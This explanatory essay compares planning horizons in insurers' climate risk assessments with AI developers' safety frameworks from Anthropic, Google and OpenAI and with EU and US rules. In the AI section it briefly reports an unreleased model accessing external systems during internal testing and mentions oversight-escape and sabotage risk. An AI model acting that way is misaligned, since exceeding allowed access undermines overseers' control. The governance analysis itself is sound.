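Some evidence suggests that boards are paying attention. EIOPA says that insurers increasingly consider the climate findings in their ORSAs when making strategic decisions. About 70% of the boards in Milliman's survey aimed to have approved climate targets by 2026. But a board can approve an emissions target without studying how a flood in 2050 would affect the company. Latvian law requires an insurer's board to approve the results of its stress tests and decide what it would do if the events occurred, so approval there doesn't show how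 seriously the board took the results.

There is much less evidence that longer assessments changed insurers' decisions. EIOPA reported that a growing number of insurers linked their climate assessments to defined management actions, but it didn't say how many, describe the actions or report whether any had been carried out. It also found that insurers in some parts of the market still made limited use of climate risks in strategic decisions and capital planning, and attributed this to the difficulty of looking further ahead.

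In the Latvian review, only one of the three insurers that analysed scenarios concluded that climate risk was material. That insurer listed the actions it planned to take but gave no details.

The clearest documented change comes from Norway, where several general insurers raised their own estimates of the capital they needed for catastrophes, including natural disasters, because reinsurance had become more expensive. An insurer can see that in its next reinsurance contract, without a 30-year scenario. The higher estimates also may not have led the insurers to hold more capital, because the ORSA does not set a capital requirement.

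None of the 31 Norwegian insurers thought it needed extra capital specifically for physical climate risk. Several argued that the ordinary capital requirement already covered part of it. One had allowed for climate risk in the capital it set aside for damage to its reputation. The insurers considered the short-term risk low or moderate, so very few saw a need for special climate measures now. Nearly all relied on general contingency plans, which included options such as paying lower dividends. Only three described specific steps they would take after a climate-related event.

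Waiting is safe for an insurer that can protect itself quickly. Many Norwegian insurers probably can, because they sell one-year policies and a national pool for natural disasters would cover most of the cost of a sudden event.

The Norwegian insurers' scenarios may have understated the risk. Most of the insurers named higher reinsurance costs as a direct effect of climate risk, but their scenarios largely left these out, so Finanstilsynet questioned how relevant the results were. One insurer modelled a major flood in which it had to bear more of the loss itself, and found a significant effect. A few others ran extensive analyses that gave them no reason to act, because they showed low risk and plenty of capital over five years.

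Insurers have also changed their investments without a long-term assessment. In EIOPA's first survey, supervisors found that the descriptive analyses didn't explicitly assess insurers' exposure to transition risk. Yet many insurers already had sustainability policies, which often ruled out investing in coal and insuring coal businesses. They may have adopted these policies because of campaigners, customers or their own values. So if an insurer has a 30-year scenario and has sold its coal shares, the scenario wasn't necessarily the reason for the sale.

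Milliman's survey suggests that climate analysis is still most common for investments. Most respondents considered the effects of climate change on their investments, but only about 30% to 50% considered its effects on areas such as capital, liabilities and operations.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, surveyed banks and insurers chosen because natural disasters could seriously affect their business. Half of the insurers said physical risks substantially affected their most important types of risk. But Auert-Bohlander, Buck and Wienstroer (2025) reported in *Considerable room for improvement* that few of the companies used early-warning indicators for climate risks. Few took sustainability risks into account in their pay policies, and none explicitly included physical risks. Most had appointed sustainability officers, but these officers could rarely give instructions to other staff.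 The sample wasn't representative, but these companies should have had more reason than most to act.

None of these reviews shows that a long scenario changed an insurer's decision. To show that, a supervisor would need to know what the insurer had planned before and why it changed its mind. For example, the imaginary coastal insurer might plan to buy a seafront building, and its board might cancel the purchase because a 30-year scenario shows that the building will become unusable.

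There may still be cases that haven't been made public. Insurers don't publish the ORSA reports they send to supervisors, and supervisors have mostly examined how well insurers assess climate risk, not what they did afterwards. An insurer may also have looked 30 years ahead and correctly decided to do nothing yet. The PRA expects an insurer that accepts a material risk to explain in its ORSA why this is appropriate. If insurers also gave the date by which they would have to act, supervisors could distinguish a deliberate decision to wait from neglect.

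### Do yearly decisions need a long forecast?

Insurers object that projections covering decades are too unreliable to guide decisions they make every year. Several made the point about annual decisions when responding to the PRA's proposals for its new climate statement, according to the policy statement PS25/25, *Enhancing banks' and insurers' approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025). They said that underwriters' short decision cycles made it difficult to connect long scenarios with changes in underwriting or in the losses a firm was willing to accept. They were also concerned about having to include results in the ORSA that did not meaningfully inform near-term decisions.

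The objection is persuasive for next year's prices. Suppose the coastal insurer expects its average flood damage of £400 per home to grow by somewhere between 1% and 5% a year. The possible range widens quickly:

| Years ahead | Damage per home at 1% growth | Damage per home at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £404 | £420 |
| 5 | £420 | £511 |
| 10 | £442 | £652 |
| 30 | £539 | £1,729 |

The insurer can set next year's premium within a range of £16. The 30-year forecast, which has a range of almost £1,200, doesn't help set it.

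The PRA replied that risks beyond the business plan can still affect short-term decisions. This answers the objection for investments, because their prices can fall as soon as expectations change. But the PRA didn't give an example of an underwriting decision that a distant risk would change.

Such decisions exist, but insurers make them less often than they set premiums. Suppose the coastal insurer is about to sign a 15-year lease on a regional office, and expects many customers to leave once the average damage reaches £600 per home. If damage grows 5% a year, that happens in a little over eight years, and the insurer will be paying for an office it doesn't need. If it grows 1% a year, that takes about 41 years and the lease is safe. A four-year assessment makes the lease look safe in both cases. The long forecast is too imprecise to set a premium, but it gives the insurer a good reason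 to ask for a shorter lease.

The PRA partly accepted the insurers' point. It said the examples in its proposals were not new requirements, and it let firms decide how to reflect climate risk in the losses they would accept. The PRA received 59 responses from banks, insurers and others, and none challenged the case for regulatory action.

Life insurers also keep their assessments short, which yearly repricing can't explain. Most of the Norwegian life insurers thought transition risk was more serious than physical risk because they hold investments for decades. Yet only one of the nine had considered a climate scenario more than ten years ahead.

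## Is the short horizon the real obstacle?

A short horizon is the main obstacle only when a firm will suffer the distant harm itself and must start preparing now. Other firms may foresee the harm clearly and ignore it because they expect to have left by then or because other people will suffer it. Some investors already charge for risks far beyond the period a business plan covers, which also suggests that short-sightedness is only part of the problem.

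### Distant harm and harm to others

In Carney's description of the tragedy, the harm comes far in the future and falls on other people, namely future generations. Because climate change has both features, it is hard to tell which one causes the inaction.

A hypothetical factory shows the difference between the two. Treating its waste would cost £1 million a year, or about £12.5 million in today's money over 20 years at a 5% discount rate. The table shows whether treatment would be financially worthwhile for the factory, depending on what the untreated waste would do.

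| Effect of untreated waste | Who loses | Does treatment pay over 4 years? | Over 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrodes the factory's pipes, £3 million a year from next year | The factory | Yes | Yes |
| Ruins the factory's own site in year 20, £60 million | The factory | No | Yes |
| Kills fish downstream, £3 million a year from next year | Fishing businesses | No | No |
| Ruins a nearby town's land in year 20, £60 million | Residents | No | No |

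A longer planning horizon changes the decision only if the waste would ruin the factory's own site, a loss worth about £22.6 million today. The fish die within the period covered by even the shortest plan, but the factory still has no financial reason to save them. This is why Mark Roe objected to blaming short-termism for pollution.

Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. In his speech on the tragedy of the horizon, Carney said that the allocation of capital should reflect "fundamentals, including externalities", but the name he chose for the problem refers only to time.

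A defender of Carney can reply that the two causes reinforce each other. Suppose a new law requires the factory to compensate the town. The factory now bears the £60 million loss, but a four-year plan still leaves it out, so the law works only if the factory also plans further ahead. A long delay also makes it harder to make the factory pay. The fishing businesses can sue next year, but in 20 years the owners may have taken their profits and closed the company, and some of the residents who will lose their homes have not been born yet.

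A firm that will suffer from climate change may still be unable to prevent it. The imaginary coastal insurer could foresee the flood of 2050 in perfect detail, but cutting its own emissions would barely change the sea level. An assessment with a long horizon could lead it to help pay for a tidal barrier or find customers inland, which would protect the insurer without slowing climate change.

### Can a firm leave before the harm arrives?

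In May 2022 Stuart Kirk, HSBC's head of responsible investing, told a Financial Times conference that investors need not worry about climate risk. HSBC's typical loan lasted six years, he said, and "What happens to the planet in year seven is irrelevant to our loan book." He also showed a slide stating that climate risk was too far in the future to matter for most companies, even if it wasn't negligible (Barrett 2022, *There's a reason why regulators want bankers to start planning for climate*). HSBC suspended Kirk, although its executives had approved the speech months earlier.

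Barrett replied that nobody can deal with climate change within a single six-year period, so regulators are right to make banks prepare now. The Asset, a financial publication, defended Kirk, arguing that he was describing the bank's present loans, not dismissing the planet's future. Both points can be correct, since Barrett was concerned with what society needs and Kirk with what a bank can lose.

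Kirk's argument has gaps even as a claim about the bank's own losses. A bank whose loans average six years can still hold much longer ones. If it makes nine four-year loans and one 24-year loan, the average is six years, but the 24-year loan is still exposed to what happens in year 20.

Repayment of a six-year loan can also depend on events after the loan ends. Suppose a bank lends £10 million against a seafront building that earns £1 million of rent a year. The borrower pays only interest for six years and plans to repay the £10 million with a new loan. If the building still has 24 years of rent to come in year 6, it would be worth £13.8 million at a discount rate of 5%. If new flood maps show that it will become unusable after year 17, only 11 years of rent remain and it is worth £8.3 million. No sensible lender will then offer £10 million against it. The first bank could lose £1.7 million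 in year 6, more than a decade before the building becomes unusable.

Kirk's reasoning works better if the borrower repays the whole loan from six years of income. The bank could also protect itself by lending less at the start, but it would need to look 17 years ahead to know that it should.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, made a broader argument about the whole financial system in *Climate risk to the financial system* (2021). He defined a climate risk to that system as a sudden, unexpected change in the weather's probabilities that causes losses large enough to exhaust banks' equity (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and long-term debt, and to make short-term lenders rush to withdraw their money. He noted that the loans for 2100 have not been made yet, and regulators can assess balance sheets only five or at most ten years ahead. He found nothing in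 climate science to suggest such an event within that period.

In *Testimony of John H. Cochrane to US Senate Committee on Banking*, Cochrane pointed out that banks failed in 2008 because of mortgage investments made in 2006, not bets on radio made in the 1920s. By the same reasoning, he expected trouble in 2100 to come from investments made in 2095.

Cochrane also doubted that a transition to clean energy would cause a financial crisis. Investors already know that oil and coal companies will decline, so the companies lose more value only if the decline is faster than expected. The losses would fall on shareholders and long-term bondholders, who can't demand their money back as short-term lenders can. Makers of typewriters and horse-drawn carriages declined without causing a crash, whereas the crashes of 1929 and 2000 followed booms in new industries. He therefore considered a bubble in green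 companies the greater danger.

Cochrane's remedy was to require much more equity capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, including those nobody has modelled. He noted that regulators had run stress tests for a decade without considering a pandemic. Schmedders and van der Ploeg (2021) called the position he represented "a counsel of despair" and replied that the 2008 crisis had shown regulation matters. But Cochrane also wanted regulation, in the form of higher capital requirements.

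A better reply is that a firm can fail without endangering the financial system. An ORSA concerns one insurer's survival. Even if Cochrane is right about central banks, the coastal insurer would still need to look 23 years ahead if its barrier takes 22 years to build. His rule about 2095 also fails for long contracts, since a life insurer that sells a pension to a 65-year-old in 2070 may still be paying it in 2100. Extra equity would help an insurer absorb losses, but it wouldn't build a barrier or keep a family's home insured.

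Cochrane argued that anyone who expects climate disasters soon should favour rapid adaptation, such as building dikes and clearing brush, because even aggressive emissions cuts would not lower temperatures in time. His argument supports looking ahead, since some dikes take decades to plan and build.

### What limits a firm's ability to leave

Leaving is difficult if too many firms try it at once. A fund that owns 2% of the seafront buildings on a coast can probably find buyers. But if funds that own 40% of them decide to sell in the same month, the price may collapse before the sales go through, because most potential buyers will have seen the same flood maps. A firm that relies on leaving therefore has to forecast its competitors' decisions as well as the flooding.

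Insurers can stop renewing policies without finding a buyer, but regulators may control the prices they charge, as in California. On 26 May 2023, State Farm (2023) announced that State Farm General, its homeowners' insurer there, would stop accepting new applications for home and business property and casualty insurance the next day. The company blamed sharply rising construction costs, rapidly growing exposure to catastrophes and a difficult reinsurance market. The decision did not cover personal car insurance, and the company continued to serve existing customers.

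Ten months later, State Farm (2024) announced that it would also drop about 72,000 existing policies, about 42,000 of them on commercial apartment buildings, over about a year starting in July 2024. These were just over 2% of State Farm General's policies in California, so the company remained heavily exposed there two years after it stopped taking new customers. It might have left faster if it had wanted to leave completely. Still, the coastal insurer should not assume that it can withdraw from its whole market in a year.

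State Farm also blamed "decades-old insurance regulations". California regulates premium increases, and insurers had complained for years that it approved them too slowly to keep up with wildfire risk, according to Inland News Today's *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026). But the state has less power over withdrawals. In its *Consumer Alert on State Farm's Decision* (2023), the California Department of Insurance told residents that it could not legally control a company's business decision. An insurer that considers the permitted price too low can therefore stop selling policies.

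Assessing risk over a longer horizon would not have removed this obstacle, because even an insurer with an excellent forecast of future fires needed permission to reflect them in its premiums. State Farm already knew that its catastrophe exposure was growing, and the reasons it gave concerned present costs.

Since January 2025, California has let insurers use forward-looking catastrophe models and include reinsurance costs when they set rates, as long as they meet a commitment to high-risk areas. They can meet it, for example, by increasing the number of policies they hold there by 5% or by taking enough customers out of the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort. Sumagaysay (2026) reported in CalMatters that companies were starting to sell new policies again. State Farm has also filed plans to return, but only for owners who have made their homes more resistant to wildfire, according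 to Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*.

The return may be small so far. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, counted commitments to write 12,189 new policies since January 2025, about a sixth of the number State Farm alone had decided to drop. Over the same period, insurers requested or secured $571 million in rate increases under the new rules. Only five of the ten companies that asked for increases had committed to selling more policies, although some of the others said they already met the requirement. The state's insurance department called the group's figures incomplete and premature but had not published its own. The group's actuary acknowledged that the figures count promises in company filings, not sales.

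An insurer that withdraws leaves households with the long-term risk it has avoided. A family with a 30-year mortgage needs insurance throughout, but its insurer has promised cover for only one year. The family may also be unable to sell, because a buyer would struggle to find insurance too. If the insurer can leave easily, its short horizon does not threaten its own survival, but it becomes a serious problem for its customers.

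### Do investors already look beyond the plan?

American municipal bonds are a good test of how far ahead investors look. Cities, counties and school districts, which can't move away from a rising sea, repay these bonds largely from local taxes and fees. The same place may issue some bonds that mature in a few years and others that mature in a few decades, so researchers can see whether lenders charge more for longer exposure to the risk.

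*An inconvenient cost* (Painter, 2020) found this pattern. Counties more likely to suffer from climate change paid more in fees and interest to issue long-term bonds, but not short-term ones. The gap widened after the 2006 Stern Review, a prominent British report on the economics of climate change, and came mainly from borrowers with lower credit ratings.

Painter compared bonds from exposed metropolitan areas with other bonds issued in the same state and year. He measured exposure using another study's estimates of the share of economic output each city would lose every year if the sea rose by 40 centimetres. An additional projected loss of 1% of output raised the annual cost of long-term borrowing by 0.234 percentage points, or $234,000 a year on a $100 million bond.

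The comparison between long and short bonds is the best part of the design. If lenders simply disliked coastal cities, they should have charged more for both. But the exposure measure covered only 17 large metropolitan areas and treated inland suburbs the same as towns on the shore.

*Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) makes a finer comparison, between school districts in the same county whose bonds traded in the same month. It covers 18,366 bonds from 238 districts between 2001 and 2017, and measures exposure as the share of a district's properties that a six-foot rise in sea level would affect.

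Around 2011, investors began to charge exposed districts more, and the difference became statistically significant in 2013. By 2015, a rise of about ten percentage points in the share of exposed properties added 5.3 basis points to borrowing costs, or $53,000 a year on $100 million borrowed. The effect was larger for long-maturity bonds, and it remained when Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues controlled for the risk of hurricane flooding.

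They also re-examined Painter's data and found that his effect was largest in 2009, just after the financial crisis. From 2010 to 2016, it was negative or statistically insignificant in every year. Exposed cities may therefore have paid more because the recession hit them harder, not because lenders worried about rising seas. Painter's estimate of 23.4 basis points also looks too large. In their model, it would imply a fall of about 25% in the value of the income that supports the bonds, much more than the flood estimates he relied on.

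The later study therefore confirms that some investors charge more because of distant sea level rise, but the effect it supports is much smaller and began later. In an earlier draft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that short-maturity bonds also had higher borrowing costs by the end of the period. This counts against Kirk's view that a lender can ignore whatever happens after its loan ends. A school district that expects to lose its tax base may have trouble borrowing again when its current bonds come due.

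Research on other hazards gives mixed results. *Pricing Climate Risks* (Jeon, Barrage and Walsh, 2025) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in future wildfire risk, a typical difference between places, added 14 basis points to the cost of new municipal bonds and 26 to bonds already trading. The 2026 revision reduced these estimates to 7 and 8 basis points. Lenders still appear to look ahead, but such a large revision shows how much the result depends on the method. Brookings' *Quantifying climate change risks to the cost of municipal borrowing* describes research in which communities especially exposed to heat stress also paid more to borrow.

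The largest of these studies, *Climate, race, and the cost of capital in the municipal bond market* (Smull, Kodra and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 712,000 bonds, found no meaningful penalty for physical climate risk, and concluded that the market misprices it. Half of the bonds had six years or less left to run, so their owners had little reason to worry about climate risks in 2050.

But a short horizon can't explain the whole result, because the risk scores that Smull and colleagues used estimate losses from floods, wildfires and hurricanes in today's climate. Someone who lends to a city for six years is exposed to these losses. Investors may be neglecting a present danger, or they may reasonably expect cities to repay after a disaster, since only 113 municipal bonds defaulted between 1970 and 2019. The data are also imperfect. Only about 1% of the market trades on a given day,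 and many of the prices were estimates.

Together, the bond studies suggest that investors look ahead for roughly as long as their own money is at risk. This weakens Carney's broad claim about the horizons of "most actors". It counts less against his concern about banks and property insurers, whose contracts are often short.

### Would better information change behaviour?

Carney expected that once companies disclosed their climate figures, analysts would start to use them and investors would ask for more. Yet he noted that over 90% of FTSE 100 companies already took part in some climate reporting scheme in 2015. He blamed the schemes' limited effect on a lack of consistent and comparable figures, but a sceptic could answer that investors had little use for the figures.

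The bond market gives some support to each side. The extra borrowing cost for exposed school districts rose as scientists published higher worst-case projections of sea level, so new information probably affected prices, though partly by making investors less certain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that disagreement between the projections predicted the extra cost better than the middle projection did. They warned that better science could reduce this uncertainty or, as in the 2010s, increase it.

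A higher borrowing cost may also be too small to change what a borrower does. A district that pays an extra $53,000 a year for 30 years loses about $0.8 million in present value. Avoiding that loss would cover only a small part of the cost of a $20 million sea wall. The district might still build the wall, but it would need another reason, such as protecting homes and schools.

Reporting can also become more common without becoming more useful. Cotality, a company that sells climate risk data, reports that the share of municipal bond offerings mentioning climate change rose from 16.5% in 2017 to 53.5% in 2025, but it warned that the quality had not necessarily improved. A lender can learn almost nothing about which streets will flood, or when, from a sentence stating that climate change may affect a city's finances.

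Ten years after Carney's speech, Ducoulombier argued in *The tragedy of the horizon, act II* that a focus on disclosure had delayed difficult but vital action by policymakers. Ducoulombier, who directs a programme on climate regulation at the EDHEC Climate Institute, credited the speech with making climate change a recognised financial risk. The task force that followed set a global standard for voluntary reporting and inspired mandatory rules. But he wrote that better measurement improves management only with the right incentives and policies.

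Ducoulombier wanted supervisors to redesign the rules for financial institutions to reward firms for managing climate risks and financing the transition. Carney had rejected changing capital rules for this purpose in 2015. Ducoulombier also called for clear and lasting government policy through regulation, taxes and public spending. Here he was closer to Carney, who had said that information would work only if policy was credible.

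Cochrane criticised disclosure for almost the opposite reason. He told the Senate that regulators wanted firms to report "absurdly fictitious" climate risks so that investors would stop funding fossil fuels, a decision he thought belonged to legislators and environmental agencies. He and Ducoulombier would disagree about most climate policies, but both thought elected governments should make the main decisions openly.

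The information still has value despite these criticisms. Governments need to measure emissions to tax them, and courts need evidence of what a company knew. Ducoulombier himself wanted to preserve sustainability reporting. He warned that some groups were calling for its end just as better models were making the data more useful for pricing assets and testing firms' resilience.

### What a longer assessment could fix

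A longer assessment can help a firm that has overlooked a loss it will bear and can still do something about. Examples are the factory that is slowly ruining its own site, the bank that expects somebody else to refinance a doomed building, and the life insurer that will owe pensions after its planning period ends. The assessment would give each of them a reason to act that its ordinary plan leaves out.

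A longer assessment can't make a firm pay for harm to other people. A firm whose factory pollutes a town's land will keep polluting it until a tax, a law or a credible threat of legal action changes the firm's costs. The length of the assessment matters after that, because the firm has to notice a bill that is due in 20 years. A longer assessment also can't give an insurer permission to raise its prices, or create buyers for assets that every owner wants to sell.

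When an insurer can leave safely, a longer assessment may make its customers worse off. The coastal insurer might discover from a 30-year projection that its business will become unprofitable in year 15, and start withdrawing in year 10. If it told residents this, they would have years to raise their floors, campaign for a barrier or move. But insurers don't publish their ORSA reports, so the residents might learn of the danger only when the insurer refused to renew their policies.

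## How far ahead do AI developers look when they assess their own risks?

AI developers mostly assess what their models can do at the time of testing. They repeat the assessment every few months or with each major release, far more often than insurers do, but they rarely have to estimate what their models will be able to do a year later. The clearest duty to forecast comes from the EU's code of practice, under which developers estimate when their models will pass the highest level of risk reached so far. Anthropic also publishes dated goals for its safeguards, but the last is due in July 2027.

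### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026. Under the version that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.

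For each threat, Anthropic must explain how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether its models have crossed a capability threshold. Under the heading "Looking forward", it must outline its plans to monitor and reduce the risks. It doesn't have to estimate when its models will cross the next threshold.

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The next report may appear as late as mid-February 2027, when the information in the August one will be seven months old. The newsletter writer thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

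Two rules shorten the gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

Outside checks take longer. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 16 weeks after the coverage date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The two organisations could therefore still disagree in November about what models had been able to do in July.

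More frequent assessments aren't always better. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests of its models from the original three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic also admitted that year that its techniques didn't let it confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and that it had relied partly on rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk at the time but that it might need numerical predictions later.

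The 2024 policy did require informal estimates of how larger models and further research would change the test results. It also carried over a promise to design the tests for the next safety level before the company needed them. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025 as needlessly complex. The current policy replaces detailed lists of future safeguards with a more general requirement for strong arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, which is understandable when nobody knows what the next model will be like, but with a list, staff at least knew what they had to build.

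Anthropic does need a forecast to decide whether a model has crossed one of its current thresholds, the one for dramatically accelerated AI research. It will consider the threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

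### A roadmap of less than nine months

Anthropic sets out its future safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic listed five goals with target dates. The earliest, a policy proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access, was due on 15 December. The latest, broadly strengthening the company's security against theft and sabotage, was due on 1 July 2027, just over eight months after Anthropic listed the goals.

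*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's roadmap as a list of goals for the coming months and years that are not hard commitments. So far the target dates have mostly been months away. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and retired goals, lists targets between April 2026 and January 2027 for those set in February 2026.

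Anthropic postponed part of a security project from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements, but it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the human testers.

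In the roadmap, Anthropic also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. The roadmap gives only this earliest plausible date, without a probability or a most likely date. The earliest date is more useful for planning safeguards, because a firm that prepares for the most likely date will be late if the threat comes sooner.

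By that measure, some of the work may already be late. The security goal due in July 2027 could be met several months after the ability it is meant to guard against misuse or theft arrives. In May 2026, Anthropic also doubted that it could move its work onto isolated computer networks within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If both estimates were right, the move would take longer than the time available, a reverse mismatch. By October, the company had built prototypes, studied the systems that would take longest to change, and planned to isolate some of the computers that run its models.

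### Google and OpenAI assess each model

Google schedules its risk assessments around model releases and updates rather than at fixed intervals. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI division Google DeepMind published in April, the company assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. When it updates a model, it checks whether the model's abilities have grown materially, and it repeats the full assessment if that growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses a single model.

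Google looks a short way ahead. It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Its horizon is therefore the time between assessments, however long that is. To choose a sensible alert threshold, staff have to estimate how quickly models will improve in that time, but not when a model will reach each critical level. Google may test more often if progress is faster than expected.

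Google may also decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level that calls for them, because it can't always anticipate what later models will need. This works for a filter that staff can build in a few weeks, but if the right safeguard takes a year, Google must either wait or accept weaker protection. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a frontierrisk commentary, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

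OpenAI also ties its risk assessments to its models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, so the time between reviews depends on how often it releases such models.

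Reviews at release can miss dangers that arise earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review comes earlier than before, but both still assess a model that already exists.

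### The EU's request for a forecast

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models and calls for each developer to define tiers of risk, for example by describing what a model at each tier could do.

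The developer must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must explain its reasoning, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a developer has defined three tiers of cyberattack capability and its best model has reached tier 1. It might estimate a 20% chance that a model will reach tier 2 within six months and a 70% chance within 18 months. The developer also has to describe the safeguards each tier would require. If the tier 2 safeguards take a year to build, it should start now, because a model could well reach tier 2 before they are ready.

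Under the code, the forecast extends to the next tier, whether that is three months or six years away. This avoids a problem with insurers' ORSA, whose horizon usually comes from the business plan. But the request covers only the next tier, so a developer could apparently comply without giving a date for tier 3. If progress is fast, work on the tier 3 safeguards may need to start earliest.

The code also requires a developer to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose risks haven't changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as a date or an amount of computing power. The public may see only a summary of these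 documents, so outsiders may be unable to compare a developer's forecasts with what happened.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the code and California law. It applies to models OpenAI has released. For the risk that a model escapes oversight, it also applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the approach.

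### Deadlines in American rules

The deadlines in American rules mostly govern how soon a developer must report something. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

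The quarterly summary matters because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The summary gives the state a more recent picture than a yearly review would. But the law doesn't require the developer to include an estimate of what its models will be able to do next quarter.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news outlet The Paypers. The 72-hour deadline helps the state respond to incidents but doesn't make developers look further ahead when they assess their risks.

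Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American state law to do so. An auditor could check whether a developer ignored its own forecasts, but only if the developer had made some. The first yearly audit will come at least a year after the date when Anthropic thinks automated research could become plausible.

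Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines don't specify how far ahead the teams and auditors must look when they assess risks, though the January standards could.

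The ORSA appears in the last row for comparison.

| Instrument | Object assessed | Assessment horizon | Review interval | Forecast required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Public models and the riskiest internal ones | Present, as of the coverage date | 3–6 months, plus separate analyses of some new models | Plans, but no dated forecast |
| Anthropic's roadmap | The firm's safeguards | Latest goal about 8 months ahead in October 2026 | No fixed interval | No, though it contains one |
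| Google's framework | One model | Until the next assessment | Before first external release and after material changes | Only through alert thresholds |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | One model | Present | Each frontier release | No dated forecast |
| EU code of practice | The firm's framework and each covered model | Until a model passes the highest tier reached | Framework 12 months; leading models generally 6 months | Yes, with reasons |
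| California's SB 53 | The firm's framework, new models and internal use | None set | Framework yearly; internal use usually every 3 months | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The firm's framework and incidents | None set | Incidents within 72 hours | No dated forecast |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The firm, through an audit | None set | Audits yearly from 2028 | Not through the audit duty |
| White House accord | The firm's safety team and controls | None set by the deadlines | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Not by the deadlines |
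| ORSA | The whole insurer | Usually 3–5 years, sometimes decades | Usually yearly | Yes, a projection of capital needs |

### Testing a model and projecting a firm

An ORSA projects an insurer's finances over the period of its business plan, whereas an AI developer usually starts with a finished or nearly finished model and asks whether it is safe to use or release.

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds it below a threshold and releases it. The developer already plans to train a much larger model for September. That model crosses the threshold and needs a security upgrade that takes nine months to install. If the developer starts the upgrade in September, it must withhold the model until the following June or run it without adequate protection. The March assessment was correct about the March model, but the upgrade needed to start the previous December to be ready by September.

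An AI developer's risk assessment, like an insurer's, must look ahead at least as far as the lead time plus the review interval. With a nine-month lead time and assessments every six months, that is 15 months. This is further ahead than any target date on Anthropic's October roadmap, but well within the period a normal insurer's business plan covers.

The developer could use the ORSA's method. Its business plan should already include forecasts of how much computing power it will have, when it will train new models and how many customers it will have. Staff could estimate what each planned model might be able to do, list the safeguards it would need, and check whether the company will have the people and equipment in time. They could do this for the whole firm, including models it never intends to release.

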